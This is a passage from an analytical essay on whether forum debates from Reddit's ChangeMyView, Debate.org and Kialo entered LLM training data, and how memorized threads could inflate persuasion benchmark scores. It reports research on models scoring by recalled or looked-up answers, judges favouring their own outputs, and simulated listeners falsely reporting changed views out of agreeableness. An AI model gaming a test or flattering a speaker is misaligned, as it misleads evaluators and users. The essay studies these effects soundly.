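Licensed data may even contain fewer old threads than an archive does. According to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*, Reddit gives its licensees a tool that notifies them when a user deletes a post, so that they can delete it too. A dump from 2015 has no such mechanism, so it keeps posts that users deleted later.

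### Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had used bots to copy users' comments and trained Claude on them without permission. Anthropic disagreed with the claims and said it would defend itself vigorously (O'Brien, 2025, *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*). The complaint cites the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. According to The Decoder's summary, the complaint says that Anthropic had named more than 40 subreddits as high-quality sources for training Claude, but the paper uses the list only to choose data for its preference models.

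In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had blocked its crawler from Reddit since mid-May and had added no Reddit addresses since then. Courthouse News reported that Reddit disputes this, saying its logs show that Anthropic's bots accessed the site, or tried to, more than 100,000 times in the following months. Even if Anthropic's statement is correct, it covers only crawling and doesn't rule out that the company kept Reddit text collected before the block or obtained some from another source.

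The courts have not settled any of this. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright, but in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to the San Francisco Superior Court. Her order treats Anthropic as bound by Reddit's user agreement, but it relies on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits as of late September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The case might eventually force Anthropic to disclose which Reddit data it used. For now, the 2021 paper is much better evidence than the lawsuit.

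In a second lawsuit, Reddit accuses SerpApi of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results, to be sold to the AI search company Perplexity. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case go ahead in the summer of 2026. If the allegation is true, a developer could get Reddit text through search results even if Reddit blocked its crawler, though those results usually show only fragments of a thread.

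### Debate.org, args.me and Kialo

Debate.org is the easier of the two other sites to judge. Its debates were on ordinary public pages for years before it closed, and researchers copied them on a large scale. Durmus and Cardie built a corpus from the site, and a later crawl in 2019 collected it again for args.me, where most of the arguments come from Debate.org. If academics could collect the site this thoroughly, a general web crawler probably saved a good part of it too.

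The pages also showed members' votes beneath each debate, often with a written explanation of why the voter preferred one side. A model trained on complete pages would therefore have had the answers to the test by Rescala and colleagues in its training data. The site's closure prevents new crawls from collecting these pages from the live site, but it does not remove them from older crawls.

The args.me corpus reveals less because it contains arguments, each marked as for or against a conclusion, but not the votes. In a test like the one by Han and colleagues, training on it could give a persuader useful arguments, but a judge couldn't learn from it which debater had won. The corpus is free to download, so a developer could easily add it to a training set. Even a model that wasn't trained on the corpus may have been trained on most of the same text from debate.org.

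Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie collected claims and their votes from Kialo, so the site can be copied deliberately. But Kialo presents a debate as an interactive tree that the reader opens branch by branch. Common Crawl mostly saves what a server first sends and doesn't click through a page, so its copy of a large debate may contain only the thesis and a few claims from the top, without the deeper branches that hold most of the claims.

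These sites' terms of use show what a careful company should have done, but not whether a model was trained on the debates. Reddit's terms require a licence for commercial use of its content, but Reddit believes that developers copied it without one. Searching the open corpora is more informative, and anyone can do it, but there is no such check for closed models.

### How likely each kind of text is

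The table grades how likely it is that a model's training data includes a substantial amount of each forum's text. "Documented" means that a paper on the training data identifies the forum. "Very likely" and "likely" are judgements from the evidence above, and "unknown" means that the evidence doesn't favour either answer. All the grades apply to text from before the model's training cutoff.

| Text | Written | Models | Grade | Main reason |
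|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMV | 2013 to 2021 | Anthropic's 2021 preference models | Documented | Askell and colleagues name the forum |
| CMV | 2013 to March 2023 | Models trained on the original Dolma | Documented | CMV ranks twelfth among its subreddits |
| CMV | 2013 to early 2023 | Large commercial chatbots | Very likely | Complete archives were free, and developers are known to have used them |
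| CMV | Early 2023 to mid-2024 | Large commercial chatbots | Likely | Crawlers could still reach the pages, but Reddit had begun to restrict bulk access |
| CMV | Since mid-2024 | OpenAI's and Google's models | Likely | Both companies have licences |
| CMV | Since mid-2024 | Models from unlicensed developers | Unknown | Anthropic says it stopped crawling, and Reddit disputes this |
| CMV | Any time | Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE | Unknown | Any CMV text would be in web pages or rewritten questions |
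| Debate.org | 2007 to 2017 | Large models trained on web text | Likely | The pages were public for years and easy to copy |
| Kialo | Since 2017 | Large models trained on web text | Unknown | Crawlers may save only the top of each debate |

Older CMV threads get a "very likely" grade partly because they can reach a model's training data by more than one route. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a thread has a 60% chance of getting in through an archive and a 50% chance through a web crawl. If the two are independent, the chance that it gets in by at least one route is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80%. In practice they aren't fully independent, since a developer who excludes Reddit would probably filter it out of both. This is the main reason the grade is no higher than "very likely" for companies that don't publish their data.

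These grades describe a forum's text as a whole, and a particular reply can easily be missing. The grades for outcomes should be lower, because in both documented cases the developers' choices removed much of the evidence about who won a delta. Anthropic's researchers dropped the bots' comments and used upvotes as labels, while Dolma's developers split up the threads. I rate it likely, rather than very likely, that a large commercial model trained on the outcome of a given older CMV thread, because that requires a fairly complete copy of the thread.

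The tests that use the Tan corpus fall in the riskiest period. The threads in OpenAI's CMV test are undated, so the test could belong in any of the rows for its models.

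## How much of a forum thread can a model recall?

A model can train on a thread and retain almost nothing from it. Recall can take three forms. In word-for-word recall, the model reproduces the exact text of a reply. In paraphrased recall, it restates the reply's argument in new words, such as the point that a ban on cars would stop deliveries to shops. In label recall, it retains which reply received the delta, perhaps without much of the reply itself. Most research on memorization concerns word-for-word recall, because a program can check for it by matching text.

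### What decides whether a model retains a text

The basic findings come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They gave a model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly.

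Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, and the share they reproduced rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. These rates are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many heavily duplicated passages in the sample. When they picked 1,000-token passages at random, the same model completed only 7%. GPT-2 XL, which hadn't trained on the Pile, completed 2%, since some text is easy for any model to predict.

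Later work has mostly confirmed these patterns. *Shared Path* (2025) found that longer prompts usually increase memorization in multilingual models too, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) still describes repetition as one of the clearest predictors of memorization. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that rare sequences made up 4.49% of what a 70-million-parameter model had memorized and 11.34% of what a 12-billion-parameter model had. Most forum replies are rare sequences, so results from small models may understate how many of them a large model retains.

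Text that occurs hundreds of times on the web usually differs in kind from text that occurs once, so the effect of repetition is hard to isolate. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how many copies of each passage to put into a model's training data, from none to 256. In a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to make its wording detectably more probable, but exact reproduction increased only with 16 or more. When they trained a model of the same size on 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies produced weaker memorization.

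Memorization also depended on when the passages appeared in training. A smaller model had forgotten them by the end if they appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized more if they appeared only in the last quarter than if they appeared throughout. Forum text used late in training, like the Reddit posts that Olmo 3's developers turned into multiple-choice questions, is therefore a bigger concern than the same text in the initial web crawl.

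A model can also store only a limited amount of data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold roughly 29 billion bits. The paper mentions a real model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves an average of about 0.002 bits per token, or 0.6 bits for a 300-token reply. Storing the reply word for word would take several hundred bits, even with the model's general knowledge of English to help. A model with a trillion parameters and the same training data would have about 72 bits per reply, which is still too few.

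This calculation extrapolates far from a result on small models. Models also divide their capacity unevenly, with some passages getting far more than an equal share and most getting almost none. Still, the calculation shows why a model can't have stored all of Reddit word for word.

### A typical reply and a famous thread

No published study seems to have measured word-for-word recall of CMV replies, so any estimate has to rest on other kinds of text. A typical reply from 2014 might appear in a training set a handful of times, in one or two crawls of the page, in a Reddit archive, and perhaps in a copy of the Tan corpus. Developers usually remove duplicates, which lowers the number further. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, Carlini and colleagues found that removing exact duplicates before training cut the share a model reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2%.

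Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) report a more recent base rate in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data. It continued 0.74% of them correctly for another 50 tokens. Of 5,000 passages from entries written after the training cutoff, it continued only one correctly, and that passage turned out to be in the training data. Wikipedia has many more mirrors than CMV, so the rate for forum replies is probably below 0.74%.

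Cooper and colleagues also show why researchers shouldn't count short matches as recall. When they asked for only ten more tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but also about 1.8% of those it hadn't, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was good prediction.

These experiments prompted the model with the actual beginning of the passage, whereas a CMV test gives it the original post but not the first 50 tokens of the winning reply. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how much the prompt matters. They searched the full training data of three open models for everything the models wrote. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the longest matching run in an answer averaged 25 to 32 tokens. When it was an ordinary sentence that didn't appear in the training data, the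 average was 13 to 18. Answers that matched a training document in full for at least 50 tokens made up 0.14% to 0.52% of answers to document openings and at most 0.03% of answers to ordinary sentences.

A CMV prompt probably falls between the two, depending on how the developer stored the forum threads. If the training data kept threads whole, a reply came directly after the original post, so a test that shows the post gives the model the same context that preceded the reply in training. If the developer split threads into separate comments, as Dolma's developers did, the post is a much weaker cue. The test's instructions and the model's later training as a chatbot weaken the cue further.

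Barmina and colleagues found a large exception when they gave the models no prompt or only one common word. The models often reproduced as much training text as they did when given real openings. Most of it was licences, computer code and templates that recur throughout the data. The nearest equivalent on CMV is DeltaBot's standard confirmation message, which a model could well have memorised without memorising any of the forum's arguments.

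A model can recall more of a famous thread because its training data may contain many copies of it. Researchers include the thread in datasets and print it in papers, journalists quote it, and later posters repeat its best lines. These copies are rarely identical, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that small changes make little difference. They trained a model on ten copies of a 100-token sequence and measured how well they could detect this from the model's behaviour. Their measure, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. It was 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.87 when they changed four tokens in each of the other nine copies, and 0.59 with a single copy. Deduplication tools that look for identical runs of 50 tokens can miss such altered copies, so a much-quoted reply may remain in the training data after exact duplicates are removed.

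How much text a model memorizes can vary widely, as tests on books show. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books in its training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a later book by the same author that the model couldn't have seen. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*, another book from the same collection. Even for *The Da Vinci Code*, only 12.3% of the text was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A persuasion test usually takes one answer or a few per post, and no CMV thread is as widely copied as a bestselling novel.

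In a writing test, a model is very unlikely to reproduce a typical winning reply word for word, though it might reproduce some distinctive sentences from a famous one. A test built from the Tan corpus contains thousands of typical threads and a few famous ones, so word-for-word recall should have very little effect on the average score.

### How much web text turns up in ordinary answers

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of what models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract training data. It covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and other 2024 models, so its figures are at least two generations out of date. It is still useful here because some of its tasks involved arguing for a position.

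Aerni and colleagues didn't have the models' training data, so they searched for matches in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted a character as overlapping if it belonged to a run of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in the collection, after discounting text copied from the prompt. A 2,000-character reply with two such runs, one of 60 characters and one of 100, would have an overlap rate of 8%.

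The researchers gave the models 3,696 prompts from 15 tasks. The average overlap rate, counting matches of at least 50 characters, ran from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Overlap with the real training data is at least this high, because that data also included newer and private text. But 50 characters is only eight or nine words, and many matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which a model could produce without memorizing a particular page. Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000, a length CMV replies can easily reach.

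The argumentative tasks were persuasive essays, film reviews, book reviews, recommendation letters and statements of purpose. Only the essays resemble CMV replies, and they had just 20 prompts, compared with 726 for film reviews and 750 for book reviews. The results for argumentative writing as a whole are therefore weak evidence about debates.

The comparison with human writers has a similar gap. For argument, Aerni and colleagues used 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training cutoffs. The median human review had no overlap, but the average was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied other sites. For short stories and explanations, the human median was also zero, and the models overlapped more than people on average. Aerni and colleagues had a collection of human persuasive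 essays but didn't use it as a baseline because many of the essays could have been in the models' training data, which is also a problem for the threads in a CMV test.

The best evidence that memory contributed to the overlap comes from news articles. Aerni and colleagues asked models for articles about real events from before and after their training cutoffs. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. News style produces some matches by itself, but the models used more existing text when they had trained on coverage of the event. Something similar may happen with an old CMV thread, though most threads get far less coverage than a news event. The comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind, and the two sets of events could have differed in other ways.

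When Aerni and colleagues told the models to write something completely original, average overlap fell from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama models and by at least three percentage points for GPT and Claude. Even then, the models occasionally reproduced runs of 600 to 700 characters. Persuasion tests ask for a convincing reply but not an original one, so their prompts don't reduce overlap in this way.

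### Arguments remembered in other words

String matching doesn't detect when a model paraphrases a Reddit user's argument. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) criticizes overlap measures in general because they can count a paraphrase as new text. *FictionalQA* (2025) finds that models very often learn facts from documents they can't reproduce. A model could therefore remember many of a thread's arguments while recalling little of its text word for word.

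Exact copying and closeness in meaning can move in opposite directions. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a small model from reproducing training text by adjusting its internal activity. At one setting, exact copying fell, but the share of outputs that were close to the original in meaning without matching it exactly rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Closeness in meaning doesn't prove recall, because two texts that continue the same passage will often be similar.

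Wei and colleagues provide better evidence because they controlled the training data. They trained some models on exact copies of invented biographies and others on varied paraphrases. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked for other details. When the training data included many copies or paraphrases of each biography, the larger model trained on paraphrases did better than the larger model trained on exact copies. The variety seems to have made the information easier to retrieve from an unfamiliar prompt.

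Popular arguments on CMV appear in many threads, worded differently each time. Dozens of people, for example, object to a car ban because of deliveries or disabled residents. A large model has probably learned these arguments well, but it would have learned them without any one thread, so removing the test's threads from the training data might change nothing. Recall of a particular reply matters more when its argument is unusual, such as one that depends on an obscure fact or a clever analogy. But the model is also less likely to remember such an argument, because it appears in fewer places.

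Nobody seems to have measured how often models reuse the ideas of particular forum replies. This would be hard because people also arrive at the same arguments independently. A study would have to test whether the ideas in a model's answers match replies from threads it had trained on more often than they match replies from similar threads it hadn't.

### How many deltas can models recall?

A delta takes much less information to store than an argument, since one bit can record which of two replies won, provided the model can also recognize the thread. Wei and colleagues found that a single copy of a test question with its answer could raise accuracy on some question sets, although the benefit sometimes disappeared when the question was formatted differently. A model could therefore retain a delta from a thread even if it can't reproduce most of the text.

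Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, provide data that puts a limit on how much of a thread a model can recall. They took 3,016 pairs of direct replies to 2,262 original posts from the Tan corpus. In each pair, only one reply had received a delta from the poster. They showed eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, one reply at a time and asked each model to play the original poster and say whether the reply had changed its view.

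Chen and colleagues studied whether models respond to arguments as people do. They don't discuss contamination, but the posters' deltas had been public for years, so a model that remembered and used them would have agreed with the posters very often. Instead, agreement was only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

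Kappa is easy to convert into accuracy here. The general formula is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the share of judgements that match the posters' and C is the share expected to match by chance. Exactly half of the replies had received a delta, so C is 0.5 however often a model answers yes. The formula then reduces to κ = 2A − 1. GPT-5.5 was right 58.9% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 54%, which fits the error rates of 41.1% to 46.1% that Chen and colleagues report.

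2A − 1 is also the largest share of labels that a model can have recalled and used, as in the paired test by Labruna and colleagues, provided it does no worse than guessing on the rest. Kappa therefore gives the limit, which is about 18% of the labels for GPT-5.5 and about 8% for GPT-4o-mini. With 6,032 judgements per model, the sampling error in each limit is about 2.5 percentage points either way if the judgements are independent. GPT-5.5's limit falls between the two limits for the paired test, 13% and 24%.

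The share of labels GPT-5.5 recalled is probably well below 18%, because a model can get some labels right just by reading the replies. Chen and colleagues found that longer replies and replies with links were more likely to win deltas, and that the models favoured both too. To reach its score of 58.9%, GPT-5.5 needed to recall only 9% of the labels if it was right 55% of the time on replies it didn't remember, and none if it was right 58.9% of the time on those replies.

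The assumption about guessing could fail if models tended to prefer the arguments that posters found less persuasive. They did so on one feature, vocabulary. Posters were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, while models preferred replies with similar vocabulary. If GPT-5.5 had been right only 45% of the time when it wasn't using memory, it could have recalled up to 25% of the labels. But accuracy that low seems unlikely, since models and posters agreed on the strongest cues.

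A more serious weakness, which the paired test shares, is that the limit covers only what the models used from memory, not what they could have recalled. The prompt asked each model to play someone whose mind might change, rather than to say what happened in an old Reddit thread.

Chen and colleagues also ran a version closer to a memory question, in which each model acted as an observer and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models answered yes less often as observers than as the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made errors on 46.8% of replies as an observer and 45.6% as the poster, so asking about the actual outcome didn't help it. Its two answers to the same reply matched only 41% of the time. If it had been relying on a remembered delta, changing roles should have made little difference to its answers.

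The models also agreed with one another more than they agreed with the posters, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548. If the models had memorized the deltas, both kinds of agreement would have been higher, so similar ways of judging more likely explain the models' agreement with one another.

Some of the labels may be misleading. Chen and colleagues counted a direct reply as unsuccessful if it had not received a delta, even if its writer persuaded the poster later in the same exchange. A model that remembered such a thread might answer that the poster changed their view, and its answer would count as wrong. Models could therefore recall a slightly larger share of outcomes than the calculation allows.

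## How could a remembered argument raise a score, and would that be an error?

How much a remembered thread can raise a score depends on the task. A model that remembers whether a reply earned a delta can answer a judging test from memory, but on a writing test, a remembered reply raises the score only if the graders find it persuasive.

### Copying, choosing and merging replies

Copying a winning reply is the simplest way to use a remembered thread in a writing test, but it would get a mediocre score. If a model answered every post in OpenAI's CMV test with a random reply from the human baseline, its replies and the human ones would come from the same pool, so each side would be equally likely to get the higher grade. With ties counted as half a win, the model's percentile score would be about 50, far below the 80 to 90 that OpenAI's models reached.

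A model would do better if it remembered several replies and copied the best one. If it chooses among k replies from the baseline pool, its score is

P = k / (k + 1)

If the model chooses the best of k replies, there are k + 1 replies including the human one it is compared with, each equally likely to be the best. The model loses only when the human reply is the best, which happens on average once in every k + 1 comparisons. It therefore scores 67 when choosing from two replies, 83 from five, and 90 from nine.

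So a model could in principle reach OpenAI's scores just by choosing well, but the formula overestimates how much this would help. It assumes that grades measure quality perfectly, but two people grading the same reply will often disagree. If chance accounts for as much of the variation in grades as quality does, and both follow bell curves, the best of five replies scores only about 73, and the model would need the best of about 20 to reach 85.

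The formula also assumes that the model can tell which remembered reply is best. In the nearest task that researchers have measured, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, asked a language model which of two CMV replies had won the delta, and it was right only 56.9% of the time. If a model remembers two replies and picks the better one with probability a, its score is (1 + a) / 3, because the better reply beats a random third one two times in three and the worse reply does so one time in three. At 56.9% accuracy, the score is only 52. A model may be better at guessing what graders like than what changed one poster's mind, but it would have to be much better to score well above 52.

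Few threads have five winning replies. Chen and colleagues found only about 1.3 winning direct replies per post, even after excluding posts that had none. A model that needed five would have to include replies that hadn't won, or replies from other threads on the same subject.

Merging remembered replies is a more promising way to raise a score. A model could take the point about deliveries from one reply to the post on banning cars, take the point about disabled residents from another, and put both into clear prose. The result isn't in the baseline pool, so k / (k + 1) doesn't limit its score. Some evidence suggests that such replies do well. In Chen and colleagues' sample, where half of all replies had won a delta, those that combined logical argument, emotional appeal and an appeal to credibility won 57% of the time, more than any other combination. Arnaudo and colleagues found that reply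 length alone predicted the winner in 59.3% of pairs, slightly more often than the language model did. Merged replies would tend to be longer and more varied. But a capable model can also write a long reply with several kinds of argument without having seen the thread, so such a reply isn't evidence of recall.

### What scores of 80 to 90 allow

A model will probably use recall on some posts and not on others. The observed score S is then an average of two scores:

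S = r·w + (1 − r)·u

Here r is the share of posts on which the model uses something it remembers from the thread, w is its score on those posts, and u is its score on the rest. Solving for u gives an estimate of how the model would do on posts it hadn't seen:

u = (S − r·w) / (1 − r)

If a model with an observed score of 0.85 used recall on 30% of posts and won 95% of the time on those, its score on unseen posts would be (0.85 − 0.285) / 0.7, or about 0.81. If it used recall on only 5% of posts, the result would be about 0.845, practically the same as the observed score. The table gives the implied score on unseen posts for other combinations.

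| Share of posts recalled | Wins 50% of the time on recalled posts | Wins 95% | Wins 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.845 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 50% | Impossible | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The 50% column represents plain copying. A model that copied random winning replies on 30% of posts would have to win every comparison on the remaining 70% to reach 0.85. Frequent copying is therefore hard to reconcile with the scores OpenAI reported, whatever the models had memorized.

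The other columns show that helpful recall can't explain most of a high score either. If the model were no better than the human baseline on unseen posts (u = 0.5), it would have to use recall on 78% of posts and win on 95% of those to reach such a score. Nobody seems to have measured the share of posts where a model uses recall (r) for a writing test, but a share that high is very unlikely given how little of a typical thread models seem to retain.

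Inflation would be greater at the lower end of OpenAI's band. If a model recalled 30% of posts and won on 95% of those, an observed score of 0.80 would imply 0.74 on unseen posts, while 0.90 would imply 0.88. An error of two to six points wouldn't change the conclusion that graders usually preferred the models' replies, but it could easily change the order of models within a ten-point band.

Recall also makes little difference to whether a model reaches the 95th percentile, above which OpenAI would have called its persuasion superhuman. Even if the model won every comparison on the 30% of posts it recalled, it would need about 0.93 on the others to reach 0.95 overall. Copying could instead make the score too low. A model that scored 0.95 on unseen posts but copied random winning replies on 10% of the test would average only 0.905, and OpenAI would have seen nothing unusual in the result.

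These estimates assume that recall causes the whole difference in scores between recalled and unseen posts, which probably exaggerates its effect. Models are most likely to remember threads on popular subjects, and their training data also contains the arguments on those subjects from many other sources. Suppose recalled posts make up 30% of the test and a model scores 0.95 on them. If it would have scored 0.90 without remembering the threads, recall adds only 1.5 points to its average.

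### When the answer is the delta

Recall can inflate scores much more in a judging test than in a writing test, because each recalled delta gives the model a certain point where it would otherwise be close to guessing. A model that is right 55% of the time without recall and remembers 10% of the labels will score 59.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. In a writing test, if recall raises the win rate from 80% to 95% on 10% of posts, the overall score rises by 1.5 points.

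Arnaudo and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a model recalls which replies won deltas. They showed GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, 1,600 posts with one reply each and asked whether the reply had changed the poster's view. Half of the replies had won a delta. In one version of the prompt, they removed anything that identified the forum. In the other, they used the same text but told the model that it came from r/ChangeMyView and explained how deltas work. They reasoned that naming the source should make a memorized outcome easier to retrieve.

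The model was right 53.6% of the time whether or not the prompt named the forum, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to +2.3 percentage points. With the forum unnamed, the model was right on 69.4% of the replies that had failed to persuade but only 37.9% of those that had succeeded, so it usually said that nobody had changed their mind. Naming the forum made it somewhat more likely to say that someone had, which raised its accuracy on the successful replies and lowered it on the others by about as much.

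If the model could recall an outcome from the text of the reply alone, accuracy would have risen equally under both prompts, and the comparison would not have shown the effect. But the low accuracy limits how often this could have happened. If the model did no worse than guessing on replies it didn't remember, it could have recalled at most about 7% of the outcomes, or 12% at the top of the confidence interval. A larger model might recall more.

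Researchers who test search engines have the same problem. They often use a language model to judge whether a passage answers a query, then check its judgements against published human labels. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) acknowledges that models may have memorized those labels, which would make them look like better judges than they are.

### When the audience is a model

In a simulated-listener test, a listener model that has trained on a thread might find the thread's arguments more convincing because they are familiar. The same could happen when a model replaces the human graders in a writing test.

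The closest evidence comes from story plots. In *Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), GPT-4 and Llama 2 predicted people's ratings well from the original synopses, but much less well after the researchers anonymized and summarized them. The paper concludes that models give unfairly high ratings to plots they have seen. But summaries lose details that may have mattered to the human raters, so memory may explain only part of the drop.

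Other researchers have studied familiarity through perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Memorized text has low perplexity, but so does any text in a style the model predicts well. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it.

More recent results suggest familiarity has a limited effect. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the answers most predictable to each judge. Judges still favoured their own answers by a ratio of 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on health questions (1 means no preference), so low perplexity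 can't fully explain self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and each judge's strictness.

Even if judges favour familiar text, the effect could lower a model's persuasion score. When a model grades a writing test, the human replies have been online for years. A grader that had memorized them might rate them too highly, which would make the new model-written replies look worse. A simulated-listener test has no human baseline, so familiarity there could only help a persuader that brings up the forum's arguments.

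*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured answers from their own model family. Models from one developer probably also share much of their training data, so if a model scores well with a judge from its own family, it would be hard to tell whether the two remember the same threads or just write alike.

How researchers set up the listener may matter more than either. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to play the original poster, 37.6% of its judgements were false reports of a changed view. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer, the figure was 8.6%. They connect this to models' tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them. A persuader can therefore get a large opinion shift from a simulated listener even if neither draws on memorised text.

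### Learning what wins without remembering a thread

Forum votes can raise the score of a chatbot trained against a preference model like the one Askell and colleagues built, even if the chatbot hasn't memorized any thread. Reddit voters, like the graders in OpenAI's test, judge exchanges they aren't part of, so the two groups probably favor similar responses.

This raises u, the score on unseen posts, as well as the score on old ones, so comparing old threads with new ones wouldn't reveal it. Removing the test's threads from the training data wouldn't eliminate it either. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" for training that draws on knowledge of how a test works rather than on its answers. The paper doesn't treat this as malpractice, but it shows that such training can distort comparisons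 between models.

A higher score reflects real skill if that skill also works outside the forum. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied when such gains carry over. They gave models extra training on semantic duplicates of problems from reasoning and programming tests, which are worded differently from the originals but need the same solution. They used duplicates of only half the test, then measured accuracy on both halves and on a related test.

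On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% on both halves, so the models had learned something that also applied to problems without duplicates. Accuracy on the related test stayed at about 28%, but guessing would have given 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. In programming, however, training on duplicates from one test also raised accuracy on another, from 55% to 67%. Training on text that resembled the test problems without duplicating them did not substantially improve accuracy on either test.

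Persuasion has no single correct solution, so these results don't apply to it directly. They do suggest that a model could get better at answering CMV posts in general without improving as much at other kinds of persuasion, such as a long conversation with a voter. A higher CMV score could reflect either this narrow improvement or a broader one, even if the threads are too new to be in the training data.

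### When the model can look up the thread

The calculation for a browsing model is the same as for recall, except that r is the share of posts for which the model finds and uses the thread. This share could be much larger than it is for recall, because search works as well for an obscure thread as for a famous one.

OpenAI doesn't treat all use of the web as contamination. Its deep research model did better with browsing on an unpublished set of virology questions, and OpenAI accepted the gain as genuine because the model had found useful information, not the answers. OpenAI also wrote that reading solutions to different hacking exercises shouldn't count as contamination. By that standard, a model can read other threads about car bans as research, but opening the test's own thread is looking up the answer. The same distinction is useful for memory, though it's much harder to see what a model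 has remembered than which pages it has opened.

### Does recall count as persuasive ability?

In a writing test, a score raised by recall is arguably not an error, because an argument that changes people's minds is persuasive wherever it came from, and a model that can produce it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. This defence does not extend to judging tests, where a model persuades nobody by remembering which comment earned a delta. It also fails when a simulated listener concedes because the argument was in its training data, since no person has changed their mind.

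Nobody seems to have made this case about forum-based tests. De Wynter and Yuan (2025) come closest in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. They set up debates between people and language models, and 11% of the participants who faced a model equipped with formal debating rules said they had changed their position. Yet when they asked other models to evaluate the transcripts, they report that the models' agreement with human annotators was near chance. They conclude that an agent can keep up a convincing debate without knowing what it is talking about. Their conclusion is about understanding rather than memory, but if a debater can persuade people without understanding its arguments, it should also be able to persuade them with arguments it didn't invent.

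Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more general version of the objection. Developers could aim to cover every common task in training, and then it wouldn't matter much whether a model could handle unfamiliar ones. This is fairly plausible for political persuasion, since people have argued about immigration, abortion and guns for decades. The human baseline also includes recall, because experienced CMV users repeat arguments that have worked before, and their scores aren't lowered for it.

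OpenAI takes the opposite view of contamination in general. It wrote in the deep research card that a model can score highly by retrieving answers, without demonstrating the ability under test, which leaves the score "artificially elevated". *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) goes further, arguing that claims of human-level performance on standard tests "cannot be taken at face value" without withheld, uncontaminated questions. It found that models did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when the researchers changed how the questions were presented.

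OpenAI classes its CMV test as a test of argumentative reasoning that measures how well models devise "an effective rebuttal or novel argument". This description is consistent with both views, because a remembered reply can be an effective rebuttal without being a novel argument.

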